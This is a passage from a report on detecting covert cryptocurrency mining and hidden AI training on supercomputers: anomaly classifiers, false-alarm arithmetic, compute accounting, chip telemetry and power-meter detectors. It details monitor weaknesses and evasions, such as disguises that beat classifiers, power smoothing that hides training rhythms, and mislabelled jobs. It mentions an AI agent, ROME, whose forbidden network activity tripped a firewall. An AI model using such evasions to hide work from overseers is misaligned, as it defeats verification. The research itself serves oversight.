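Software can instead learn what normal work looks like and flag whatever doesn't fit. Jakobsche and Ciorba suggest comparing a program with what the same user or group normally runs, or with the software expected for the allocation's purpose. This could catch a mining program nobody has seen before. It could also help detect intruders who use stolen passwords or SSH keys, as in the 2020 break-ins, since someone who logs in as a chemist probably won't run the chemist's usual software.

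They tested the idea by leaving 19 of the 92 groups out of the training data and checking whether the classifier would label their files "unknown". It did so for 75% of the 852 files from those groups, and 92% of all the files it labelled unknown came from them. These figures imply that it also flagged about 55 of the 1,793 familiar files in the test, a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The operator can adjust the classifier to catch more unfamiliar programs, but it will then flag more familiar ones too.

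On a research cluster, a job correctly labelled "unknown" could be a miner or a student's first simulation, so staff would still have to investigate it, as the American centre did.

### A hundred false alarms for every miner

Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs a day and exactly one of them is mining. The classifier always catches the miner and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it wrongly flags one innocent job in a hundred. Then

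false alarms per day = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Staff receive about 101 alarms a day, and only one is real. A user whose job sets off an alarm is about 99% likely to be innocent, even though the software classifies 99% of all jobs correctly. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 25 hours a day. Staff would probably start ignoring the alarms, including the real one.

People often overlook this effect because they consider a test's accuracy but forget how rare its target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Copos and Peisert suggest that the problem affects their method less than most searches for unusual activity, because their method learns a small set of scientific programs that seldom change. That may well reduce the false-alarm rate, but the remaining false alarms would still outnumber the miners. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier built to find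 AI training, if secret training is just as rare.

At 10,000 jobs, the 3% rate from the Basel test would mean about 300 false alarms a day. A rate of 0.5%, which the laptop tests can't rule out, would mean 50. The workload for staff could be smaller, because many alarms would come from the same few programs. If one group runs the same harmless program 40 times a day, staff can check it once and then recognise the file.

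A second signal helps much more. Suppose the operator also records which jobs stay in contact with an unfamiliar outside address, and 1% of innocent jobs do. If the classifier is equally likely to flag innocent jobs with and without such a connection, requiring both signals leaves about one false alarm a day, instead of 100, alongside the one real miner.

This works only if the two signals are independent. Steady power draw and low traffic between nodes would be a poor pair, because an embarrassingly parallel job naturally has both. The table compares the possibilities, assuming the miner always triggers both signals.

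| What triggers an alarm | False alarms per day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier alone | 100 | About 1% |
| Both signals, if they are independent | 1 | About 50% |
| Both signals, if 20% of the classifier's false alarms also trigger the second | 20 | About 5% |

Requiring two signals also makes it easier to miss a miner. If each signal independently detects 90% of miners, requiring both detects 81%. An operator might accept that to get a list short enough for staff to check properly. Outside contact and processor activity are a sensible pair for mining, since a pool miner needs both and the two signals come from different equipment.

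### What centres log, and what they do with it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology released its current guidance for supercomputers, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, on 4 May 2026. It adapts 60 measures from the institute's general security catalogue to supercomputers. The public draft of the same title, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), explains what centres should log first.

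The draft gives the highest priority to the management zone, where administrators control the system, followed by the access zone, where users log in. Storage and the compute nodes come last. This order is practical because a job on hundreds of nodes can record the same event hundreds of times, and the volume of logs can slow the machine down. The draft therefore advises centres to remove duplicates and store logs centrally. It also advises them to react quickly if logging fails, because some nodes have no disk to hold records in the meantime.

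This order suits a search for intruders trying to take over the system. It helps less against an account holder who logs in normally and mines on the compute nodes, where the draft calls for the least detail. The accounting log would probably be more detailed, because the 2024 guide by Guo and colleagues places the scheduler that produces it in the management zone.

Several other recommendations in the draft bear on mining:

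- Administrators should use separate, ordinary accounts for their own computing jobs. If a centre enforces this, a user-type job running with administrator privileges is itself a warning sign.
- Centres can inspect a copy of the network traffic, so that security checks don't hold up large scientific data transfers. This makes it more practical to watch for contact with mining pools.
- A list of permitted software may be impractical where users write their own programs, because staff would have to update it constantly. Blocking everything unfamiliar is therefore not a realistic option at many research centres.

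The draft refers centres to a 2021 memorandum on logging from the US Office of Management and Budget. The office issued new guidance in May 2026 directing federal agencies to decide what to log based on risk (Edwards, 2026, *OMB Issues Updated Federal Cyber Logging Guidance*).

A classifier doesn't have to add much load. Recording 28 event counts ten times a second for one program on each of 1,000 nodes would produce about 24 billion readings a day. But five seconds of readings was enough in the laptop tests, so checking each program for five seconds an hour would cut the total to about 34 million. A fuzzy hash only has to be computed once for each version of a program, and a power sensor on a rack puts no load on the nodes.

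Some centres already collect suitable data. Jakobsche and colleagues describe XALT, which records the libraries and an exact hash of each program, and LDMS, which gathers hundreds of measurements from processors, memory and networks. LDMS has run across thousands of nodes, on machines such as the American supercomputer Blue Waters. These tools help staff fix slow jobs and plan purchases, but a centre that collects the data does not necessarily check every job for mining.

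SIREN came closer to routine use, but its trial covered only 12 volunteers on a machine with about 200 active users a month. Neither SIREN nor the earlier experiments caught an unauthorized miner, and as far as is publicly known, none of the nine mining cases was first detected by a classifier of this kind. Some operators may use one without disclosing it, since they have good reason not to tell miners what they are looking for.

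## How does hiding AI training differ from hiding mining?

A cryptocurrency miner on a supercomputer can use as little computing power as they like but must keep communicating with outside systems. A large AI training run, by contrast, occupies hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks but can run entirely without an outside connection.

A bigger difference is that none of the known miners had permission to mine, whereas AI training is now ordinary work on research clusters. The operator therefore has to check whether a training job is the one the project declared.

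### What a training run needs

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token in a text. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Training improves the parameters in steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text, measure how wrong the predictions were, and calculate how each parameter should change. They then combine their results, update the parameters, and start on the next batch.

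A common rule of thumb gives the total amount of calculation, where an operation is one addition or multiplication:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations. The text fills roughly 70 terabytes. If each step covers 17 million tokens, training takes a million steps, and at each step the chips have to combine about 200 gigabytes of proposed changes to the model. The program also regularly saves its progress in files called checkpoints, each larger than a terabyte.

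| Property | Mining | A large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Divisibility | Works on any number of machines, in any place | Needs many chips working together |
| Interruption | Costs almost nothing | Loses the work done since the last checkpoint |
| Traffic between nodes | None needed | Heavy, at every step |
| Outside contact | Small messages for as long as the mining lasts | None needed during the run |
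| Storage | Almost none | Many terabytes |
| Duration | As short or long as the miner likes | Weeks or months |
| Benefit | Arrives in small, regular payments | Arrives once the model is good enough to use |

Training a model requires no outside contact, which is the most serious problem for the operator. Network activity was the first sign of mining in three of the nine known cases, and the foreign connection that helped expose the NSF user might never appear if someone were training a model. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised the alarm while ROME was in training, but it was reacting to the agent's forbidden network activity, not to the training. A training run works just as well on an isolated network like the one at Sarov, where mining is almost pointless.

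Someone training a model in secret has to move the training text onto the cluster and the finished model off it. In the example, the model would take up about 200 gigabytes. Such transfers would stand out in an office, but scientists routinely move files of this size. A cluster that hosts other AI projects may already store suitable text.

Hidden AI training needs many chips at once, with fast connections between them, so an operator could hinder it by limiting those connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests this approach and gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to everything else. People could still use a finished model on such a group, but the chips could not efficiently take part in a larger training run. This might suit a data centre that only runs finished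 models, but it would be a poor choice for a research cluster, because simulations and approved training also need the fast network.

Scher and Thiergart also warn that better distributed training methods could let several separate groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each train one model together. If the groups were at different institutions, they would have to exchange updates over outside connections, so operators would again have network traffic to look for, probably much more than a miner produces.

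A failed chip can halt a whole training run, but the program can restart from its last checkpoint. Many clusters limit how long one job may last, so even an approved training run often appears in the accounting log as a series of shorter jobs. An operator looking for large runs therefore has to add up a project's jobs over weeks or months.

How much the operator gains by catching someone depends on when that person benefits. A miner caught after a month keeps that month's coins unless the authorities recover them. Someone caught on the first day of a training run has nothing useful, but stopping the run halfway doesn't remove half the benefit.

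*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 tests into one scale of capability, which can be used to estimate how much capability remains when a training run is stopped early. On this scale, halving a model's training computation lowers its score by about 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12 units. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so a model trained with half the computation would be only two or three months behind. An interrupted run would probably do somewhat worse than a run planned to be that short. Still, an operator who stops an unauthorized run should also secure its checkpoints.

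### Approved training as cover

Some approved training on research machines is already very large. In 2025, for example, Swiss researchers released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters that they had trained on 15 trillion tokens using Alps, a machine at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. By the rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A perfect detector of AI training would have flagged this approved project, so the alert would not have helped anyone find unauthorized training.

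*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into checking that declared uses of AI chips are what the operator claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The same division works inside a university. Finding a miner mostly meant finding an undeclared use. Someone secretly training a model might have a declared project that also trains models, so the university would have to check whether the declaration was accurate.

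Staff can start by comparing the computing a project has used with the amount its declared work needs. For example, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 420 hours on one modern AI chip. If a project declares that run but the accounting log shows 100,000 chip-hours, it has used about 240 times as much computing as the run needs. The explanation may be innocent, since researchers repeat experiments, abandon failed runs and write slow code. But staff would have a specific question to ask, as they did when a supposed test had used $152,000 worth of computing.

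This check doesn't work if the declared project is as large as the secret one. The operator then has to look at the model, the data and the code. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, in which a verifier re-runs part of the declared work. The verifier could start from one checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data for a short stretch, and see whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint. This takes far less computing than repeating the whole run, but users must keep their checkpoints and share their data, which may be difficult with medical records, for instance.

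A category such as "safety research" or "protein modelling" is weaker evidence, because users can choose a description that suits them. Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that a rule limiting some kinds of AI work must still be effective when AI companies change or redescribe their activities to avoid the restricted category. They would rather restrict some harmless work than let harmful work through. A university would find that harder to accept, because it would delay legitimate research.

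### How long a hidden run would take

A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. This is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The computing needed is then

chip-hours = operations / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600)

For 10²⁵ operations, this gives about 6.9 million chip-hours. The table shows the formula's results for a cluster of 10,000 such chips, which has 87.6 million chip-hours available a year.

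| Operations | Chip-hours | Time on the whole cluster | Time on a hidden 5% (500 chips) | Share of a year's chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | 2.9 days | 58 days | 0.8% |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 29 days | 19 months | 7.9% |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 9.5 months | 16 years | 79% |

Training on the whole cluster would be quick but impossible to hide from other users, whose jobs would stop. Using 5% of it would be much less noticeable, but the run would last 20 times as long. At the same invented 5% weekly chance of detection as for miners, the operator would have about a 99% chance of noticing a 19-month run before it finished. Cutting the computing needed tenfold would shorten the run to 58 days and lower that chance to about 35%.

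An ordinary user would have trouble getting this much computing time. On nodes with four chips each, 6.9 million chip-hours is about 1.7 million node-hours. At one unit per node-hour, that is 17 times the 100,000 units that a large project could request on TACC's Lonestar6. Even a run of 10²⁴ operations would take more than 170,000 node-hours. The people best placed to hide a large run are therefore members of a very large approved AI project, or technical staff who can bypass the scheduler.

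A small training run of 10²² operations would be easy to hide in a large allocation because it would use fewer than 2,000 node-hours. That might be enough to adapt a published model to a new purpose, though not to train a leading model from scratch. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude such work from their proposals, which cover thousands of AI chips running for several months.

Operators can also work backwards from the last column of the table to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". The operator records what every chip was doing, and a verifier checks the records. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations over a year, the operator of this cluster would have to leave less than 7.9% of chip-hours unexplained. For 10²⁴, the limit would be 0.8%.

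It is uncertain whether anyone can keep such accurate records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the chip-hours of every job along with details such as the model and data. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If a research cluster did equally well, and the 6% was a share of all its chip-hours, about 5.3 million chip-hours a year would remain unexplained. That is too few for a training run of 10²⁵ operations but enough for seven runs of 10²⁴.

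The limit also has to apply to the combined total for all clusters that might take part. Ten clusters of this size, each with only 1% of its chip-hours unexplained, would together have 8.8 million unexplained chip-hours. That would be enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run if distributed training worked sufficiently well.

### What happens as training gets more efficient

Better mining machines made older ones less profitable, but better AI training methods make older chips more useful, because anyone who learns them can train a better model on the same hardware.

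Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate is about ninefold if they look instead at the models with the most efficient methods. They first measured how capability rose with training computation within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, where the training method stayed the same. They then attributed any further improvement in the leading models over time to better methods.

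The estimates are very uncertain. The first ranges from no change to a fiftyfold fall, and the second from threefold to fortyfold. The table shows how long a hidden run on 500 chips, started a year from now, would take to reach a capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today.

| Fall in computation over the year | Operations needed | Time on 500 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 19 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 months |
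| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 months |
| Ninefold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2 months |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10²³ | 12 days |

After two years at the central rate, the run would take 16 days. Faster chips would shorten it further.

A secret trainer may benefit less than this, because AI companies keep many of their methods to themselves and some methods help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique saves almost nothing at 10²⁰ operations but cuts the computation to a quarter at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate at every scale because they didn't have enough data to test this assumption.

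On the other hand, the table leaves out models trained by distillation, or learning from the outputs of a stronger model. Someone who used distillation might need even less computation than the table suggests.

Figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, are evidence that capable models need less computation than outsiders had assumed. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He credited rapid progress in training methods.

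A training run of just under 10²⁶ operations would still take almost 16 years on the 500 hidden chips. But after two years of sixfold annual improvements, training a model of the same capability would take a little over five months. Some Claude models used well under 10²⁶ operations, so the compute needed at the start may be lower.

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models leaves room for the most capable ones to have used more, and that how worrying this is depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov is right that the figure doesn't settle the question for the most capable models, but backslashN's concern seems justified for models slightly behind them.

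Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the higher threshold could miss some capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Even a lower threshold would need regular revision. To rule out secret training of a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today, an operator can leave at most 7.9% of this cluster's yearly chip-hours unexplained. At the central rate of improvement, the limit for a model of the same capability would fall to 1.3% after one year and 0.2% after two.

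## Can chip readings and power meters reveal hidden AI training?

A hidden training run may never contact the outside world, but it has to use electricity, and its power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle that a sensor might detect. Three studies from 2026 tested this with readings from the chips themselves, a probe on one chip's power cable, and simulated readings from a data centre's electricity meter. All three detected undisguised training very reliably, and most disguised training too. None used measurements from a working scientific cluster, where legitimate programs may produce a similar pattern.

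### Why training has a rhythm

In each training step, the chips first run the model (the forward pass), then calculate the changes to its parameters (the backward pass). The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The chips then synchronise by combining their results, and update the parameters.

Training takes about three times as much computation as inference (running a finished model to answer requests) for the same amount of text, because inference needs only the forward pass.

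Chips draw a lot of power while calculating in the forward and backward passes, and less during synchronisation, when they mostly wait for data. The chips in a large run work almost in lockstep, so these dips coincide. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for steadier power supplies in data centres, gives a drop of about 80% for an Nvidia H100. It estimates that the power draw of a run on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts.

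Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled how such swings affect the electricity grid. They assume a smaller drop, about 30% on average, and a cycle of roughly one second, with computing taking up 55% to 80% of it. The size of the drop probably depends on how much data the chips can exchange while they are still calculating.

Unlike training, mining does not alternate between calculating and exchanging data. The program most like mining in Copos and Peisert's experiment drew an almost constant current, which made it hard to recognise. Training should be easier to recognise from power use alone, but many simulations also alternate in this way.

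### Readings from the chip itself

AI chips already monitor their own activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the flow of data in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Software can collect these once a second without slowing the job, and the readings don't expose the model or its training data.

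The researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to some of the most powerful data-centre chips. Of the 867 training runs, 421 were disguised. Another 352 runs were inference, and the remaining 185 included 65 scientific calculations and 36 mining jobs. A random forest labelled each 30-second stretch of readings as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

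The classifier relied partly on how the readings changed over time, because a snapshot of a chip's activity can be misleading. In a separate test of 286 ways of using a model without training it, 101 had a balance between calculation and memory traffic within the range typical of training.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also invented 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round. The classifier detected every disguise once it had been trained on examples, so a harder test was to leave one family out of the training data and check whether the classifier still detected it.

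| Disguises the classifier had not seen | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Average for disguises designed without studying the classifier | 95.2% |
| The hardest of these | 59% |
| Average for all 20 families | 92.2% |
| The two families designed by studying the classifier | 43% and 87% |

The lowest figures matter more than the reassuring averages, because someone hiding a training run would choose a disguise that works well. They are also a good reason for an operator to keep the details of its classifier secret.

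The classifier did better on disguised training spread over several chips, detecting it at least 99.6% of the time. This is encouraging, since a large training run needs many chips. But the tests used at most eight chips, all in one computer, and a serious hidden run might use hundreds across many computers.

False alarms also add up over a long job. A job that runs for a day contains 2,880 stretches of 30 seconds, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, an innocent one would set off about 88 false alarms on average. If the errors are scattered at random, the operator can ignore isolated alarms and react only when they persist. But if they come from a few unusual programs, those programs might set off the alarm all day, and waiting wouldn't distinguish them from hidden training. The overall rate doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

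### A probe on the power cable

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current about 10 million times a second. Their 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long, covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. A random forest classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

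The parameter update was the clearest sign of training. During an update, the chip spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory instead of calculating, so the current dips briefly. Readings taken once a second would blur this dip, but the probe didn't need its full speed. Keeping only one in every 256 measurements lowered accuracy by just two percentage points, so a cheaper sensor might work almost as well.

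They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule to detect the dip from the parameter update raised that to at least 98%. The researchers had set the rule so that it caused no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set it using only some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, it did add some false alarms.

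The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. In the earlier example of 500 hidden chips, a run that would have taken 58 days would take about 80 to 190 days, giving the operator much longer to notice it by any method.

A classifier that works well in one laboratory may not work well elsewhere. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and tested them on new recordings from the same model of chip. One classifier labelled every recording of a normal stage of inference as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of those recordings but completely missed the best-hidden training run. The two studies processed their measurements differently, which may partly explain these errors. An operator would still be unwise to rely on someone else's classifier without testing it on the operator's own jobs.

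Kimpson also tried a method that needs no examples of training. The software learns from recordings of all the work that the operator has declared, and raises an alarm when the current looks different. In the main test, 188 short training episodes took place between periods of declared inference. The software detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

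The declared work was very simple, though, consisting of one small model answering requests and an idle chip. The software needed training recordings of every permitted activity. When Kimpson left out the recordings of the idle chip, idleness set off the alarm almost continuously. So did non-AI programs, which nobody had declared.

The software can also learn to treat training as normal if someone trains a model while those recordings are being made. It will then miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault. Anyone who relies on this method needs to supervise the recording and later run known training to check that the alarm still works. The test should resemble the training that is hardest to detect, because Kimpson found that a faulty monitor could still catch obvious training.

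### One meter for a whole building

Fitting a probe to every AI chip in a 10,000-chip cluster would take 10,000 probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single meter on the building's power supply could detect training instead. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one. They took the power pattern of training from Ko and Zhu and wrote their own model of inference.

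In the simulation, one large training run used 90% of the power available for AI work, and smaller training jobs used the rest. For the innocent comparison, the researchers replaced the large run with inference. The detector works in three steps:

1. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, it measures how strongly the power rises and falls at each speed between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
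3. It looks for a strong rhythm that lasts from piece to piece, allowing the speed to change gradually.

The third step matters because real training runs speed up and slow down, for example when a chip overheats. A simpler test that looked for one fixed speed caught 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% of runs whose speed drifted moderately. The new detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs at every level of drift, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

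The researchers then tested eight kinds of disguise. Only one hid training in more than a quarter of the five-minute recordings, and its strongest version hid training in up to 73% of them. But a large training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier (an outside party checking whether the operator keeps to an agreement) can combine evidence from many recordings.

For each recording, let p be the share of innocent recordings that look at least as much like training. The researchers turn this into a factor:

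factor = 1 / (2√p)

The verifier multiplies the factors together as the recordings come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical recording with no hidden run has p = 0.5 and multiplies the product by about 0.7, while a suspicious one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Five of these suspicious recordings in a row give 3,125, enough for an alarm after 25 minutes. When there is no hidden run, the factor averages about 1, so if the recordings are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most about one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, the method raised three false alarms.

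The table shows the results for the two most effective versions of that disguise.

| | Strongest version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute recordings in which training stayed hidden | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within one hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra computation needed for an equally good model | 93% | 267% |

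Almost all of the 13% of runs that went undetected for a day would probably have escaped this test indefinitely. They would still have needed 93% more computation than an open run, which the researchers reduced to 81% with better settings. The researchers measured this extra computation by training a very small model on one chip, so it could be quite different for a large model.

The meter must also take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Copos and Peisert's rack sensor would have been more than fast enough, but ordinary building meters may not be. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with about 83,000 AI chips, where the system that limits power use takes one reading a second.

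A more serious problem, illustrated by the same data centre, is that operators can smooth out the power swings that training causes. Large swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, so Meta's engineers wrote software that keeps the chips' power draw steadier. On a very large training run, it removed the visible pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%. *EasyRider* proposes doing this with special power supplies in each rack instead. An operator could install either for innocent reasons, and a steady reading from the building's meter would then be poor evidence that nobody was training a model.

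If energy storage smooths the power draw, the verifier can put the meter between the storage and the chips. This wouldn't help with software like Meta's, which makes the chips themselves draw power more steadily. The detector might still pick up a faint rhythm, but nobody appears to have tested it on a real cluster with smoothed power.

### What total electricity use can prove

A verifier could ignore the rhythm and simply ask whether the cluster used more electricity than its declared work needed. The basic equation is

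energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The energy per operation varies with the precision of the numbers, the data and the speed of the chip. Suppose the operator declares 100 operations, each of which could plausibly take between 1 and 1.5 joules. Ignoring overhead, the verifier has to accept a reading of up to 150 joules. If the declared work took only 100 joules, the operator could use the other 50 to run 100 undeclared operations at half a joule each.

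*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the paper measures capacity at the precision of the declared work, and hidden work could use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. Under strict extra conditions, such as allowing the verifier to re-run the declared work, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9%.

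Even that is a lot of computation on a large cluster. At their theoretical maximum speed, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year. If the 5.9% limit applied to them, about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations a year could remain hidden, almost twice the 10²⁵ needed for the training run. Total electricity use is therefore a useful check on other records but can't replace them.

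### Who has to be trusted with each sensor

| Sensor | Who could falsify the readings | What a verifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the chip | Anyone who controls the operator's software | A secure way to read the chip and send the results |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Whoever has physical access to the probe | Access to every monitored chip, and probably regular visits |
| Meter on the building's supply | Whoever has physical access to the meter | A sealed meter, and knowledge of any other power sources or storage |

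An operator checking its own users can rely on the chips' built-in readings, because ordinary users can't normally change them and the operator already has the equipment. But staff with administrator privileges might be able to alter these readings, as they can other local records.

Detecting hidden training is harder if the operator might tamper with the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that nobody does. To rule out tampering, they write, a verifier would need a protected way for the chips to report their readings, a digital signature to prove where the data came from, and proof that nobody had modified the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues, who studied total power, write that the protected reporting and verified monitoring software don't exist yet. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) explores whether timing and memory tests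 could show how busy a chip is when neither the chip nor the computer around it is trustworthy.

An outside probe or meter avoids this problem because its readings never pass through the operator's software. But the operator still decides what the chips do and may control the equipment that supplies their power. A verifier using a building meter also has to be sure that all the electricity passes through it.

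Using two kinds of sensor makes cheating harder. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one of their computers into an ordinary smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's. For undisguised AI and scientific jobs, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts. Some of the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, which raised this to 180 to 230 watts. The plug measured the extra power, which the chip's readings didn't include.

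### What would happen on a scientific cluster

The published false-alarm rates probably don't apply to a research cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's scientific jobs included Fourier transforms and simulations of many bodies attracting one another. Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI programs were mostly single operations, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. Neither study included a climate model running across a hundred nodes, which is the kind of job a research cluster runs.

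Such a model could produce power readings much like those from training. It divides the atmosphere into regions and gives each node some of them. The nodes calculate what happens over a short period, exchange results with the nodes handling neighbouring regions, and repeat. If each round takes about a second, the cluster's power draw may rise and fall as often as it does in a training run.

Kimpson and colleagues tested five activities that produce no trained model, including a stream of inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and a non-AI program deliberately given a training-like cycle. Each of three decision rules labelled all five as training in at least 97% of recordings. These recordings were also simulated. The result shows that a non-AI program with such a cycle would be labelled as training, but not how common such programs are. An operator could find out by recording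 the programs its users run most often.

Better software can't fully solve this problem. If two programs produce the same power trace, no detector that uses only the trace can tell them apart. The hardware can also produce misleading signals. On a real A100, the researchers found that whenever the workload varied, the chip's own power management produced a cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times a second, overlapping the frequency range their detector searches.

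Other jobs can also hide a training run from a building meter. Suppose someone trains a model on 5% of a cluster's chips, and those chips draw 30% less power during each synchronisation. If all the chips normally draw similar amounts, the cluster's total chip power changes by only 1.5%. A rhythm that small might still be detectable, but the smallest share that Kimpson and colleagues tested was 20%. A busy research cluster could also be running dozens of other jobs with their own power rhythms.

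Some of those jobs may be approved training runs, and the meter can't show which project a rhythm belongs to. The operator could compare when a rhythm starts and stops with the job times in the accounting log, much as the ROME team matched firewall alerts with the agent's activity. This would work best for a rhythm that continues when no approved training job is running.

Readings from individual chips are more useful here, because the scheduler normally records which job is using each chip. The operator can check whether the readings fit the job, instead of searching the whole cluster for anything that looks like training. Signs of training on chips assigned to a fluid simulation, or to no job at all, would be a good reason to investigate. Readings from unassigned chips could expose technical staff who bypass the scheduler, provided they haven't altered the readings.

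A mismatch still wouldn't prove wrongdoing. Many scientists now combine simulations with AI, so a fluid dynamics project might legitimately train a small model. Staff would have to ask the project's researchers about it, as the American centre did when it found unfamiliar processes in a user's account. Because of the base-rate problem, most mismatches would probably have an innocent explanation.

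Kimpson's method of flagging everything undeclared might suit a group of chips that runs only a few known models. It would be much harder to use on a cluster like this, where a list of permitted software is often impractical for the same reason.

None of these sensors helps much when a project has permission to train one model but secretly trains another, because the readings would show training either way. The operator would still have to check that the work matches what the project declared.

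## What changes when the institution itself hides the training?

In every known mining case, the institution wanted the mining to stop once somebody noticed it. The American centre cut the suspicious connection, CSIRO called the police, and the ROME team searched its agent's logs. If an institution were itself secretly training an AI model, its staff might notice similar signs, but their managers would want them to keep quiet.

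The mining cases are therefore fairly direct evidence about users hiding work from an operator, but only partial evidence about an operator hiding work from an outside verifier.

### Hiding from an operator and hiding from a verifier

An operator looking for a dishonest user has most of the advantages, because the user controls little more than the job and the excuse for it. The operator keeps the accounting log, owns the sensors and can inspect any job. It can also act on a suspicion straight away, as the American centres did when they froze the accounts of a whole research group.

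A verifier has these advantages only if the operator grants them. The operator might give the training run a false project name or leave it out of the accounting log. Scher and Thiergart warn that a data centre under an international agreement has "effectively one customer", who can break a large training run into smaller jobs that look harmless. A cloud company can assume that most of its customers aren't working together.

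An operator can also train much faster than a user can. On the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples, a user who kept to 5% of the chips would need 19 months for a run of 10²⁵ operations. An operator who took half the cluster would need about two months. The verifier would have less time to notice, although a run that size would displace a lot of other work.

In both situations the run needs chips, electricity and storage, and people who aren't in on the secret may come across signs of it.

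### Who inside the institution could notice

Suppose a national research institute trains a model on half of its cluster for two months and describes the work as a weather simulation. The table lists the people who might notice that something is wrong.

| Role | What they might see | What management could do | Did this role notice in a mining case? |
|---|---|---|---|
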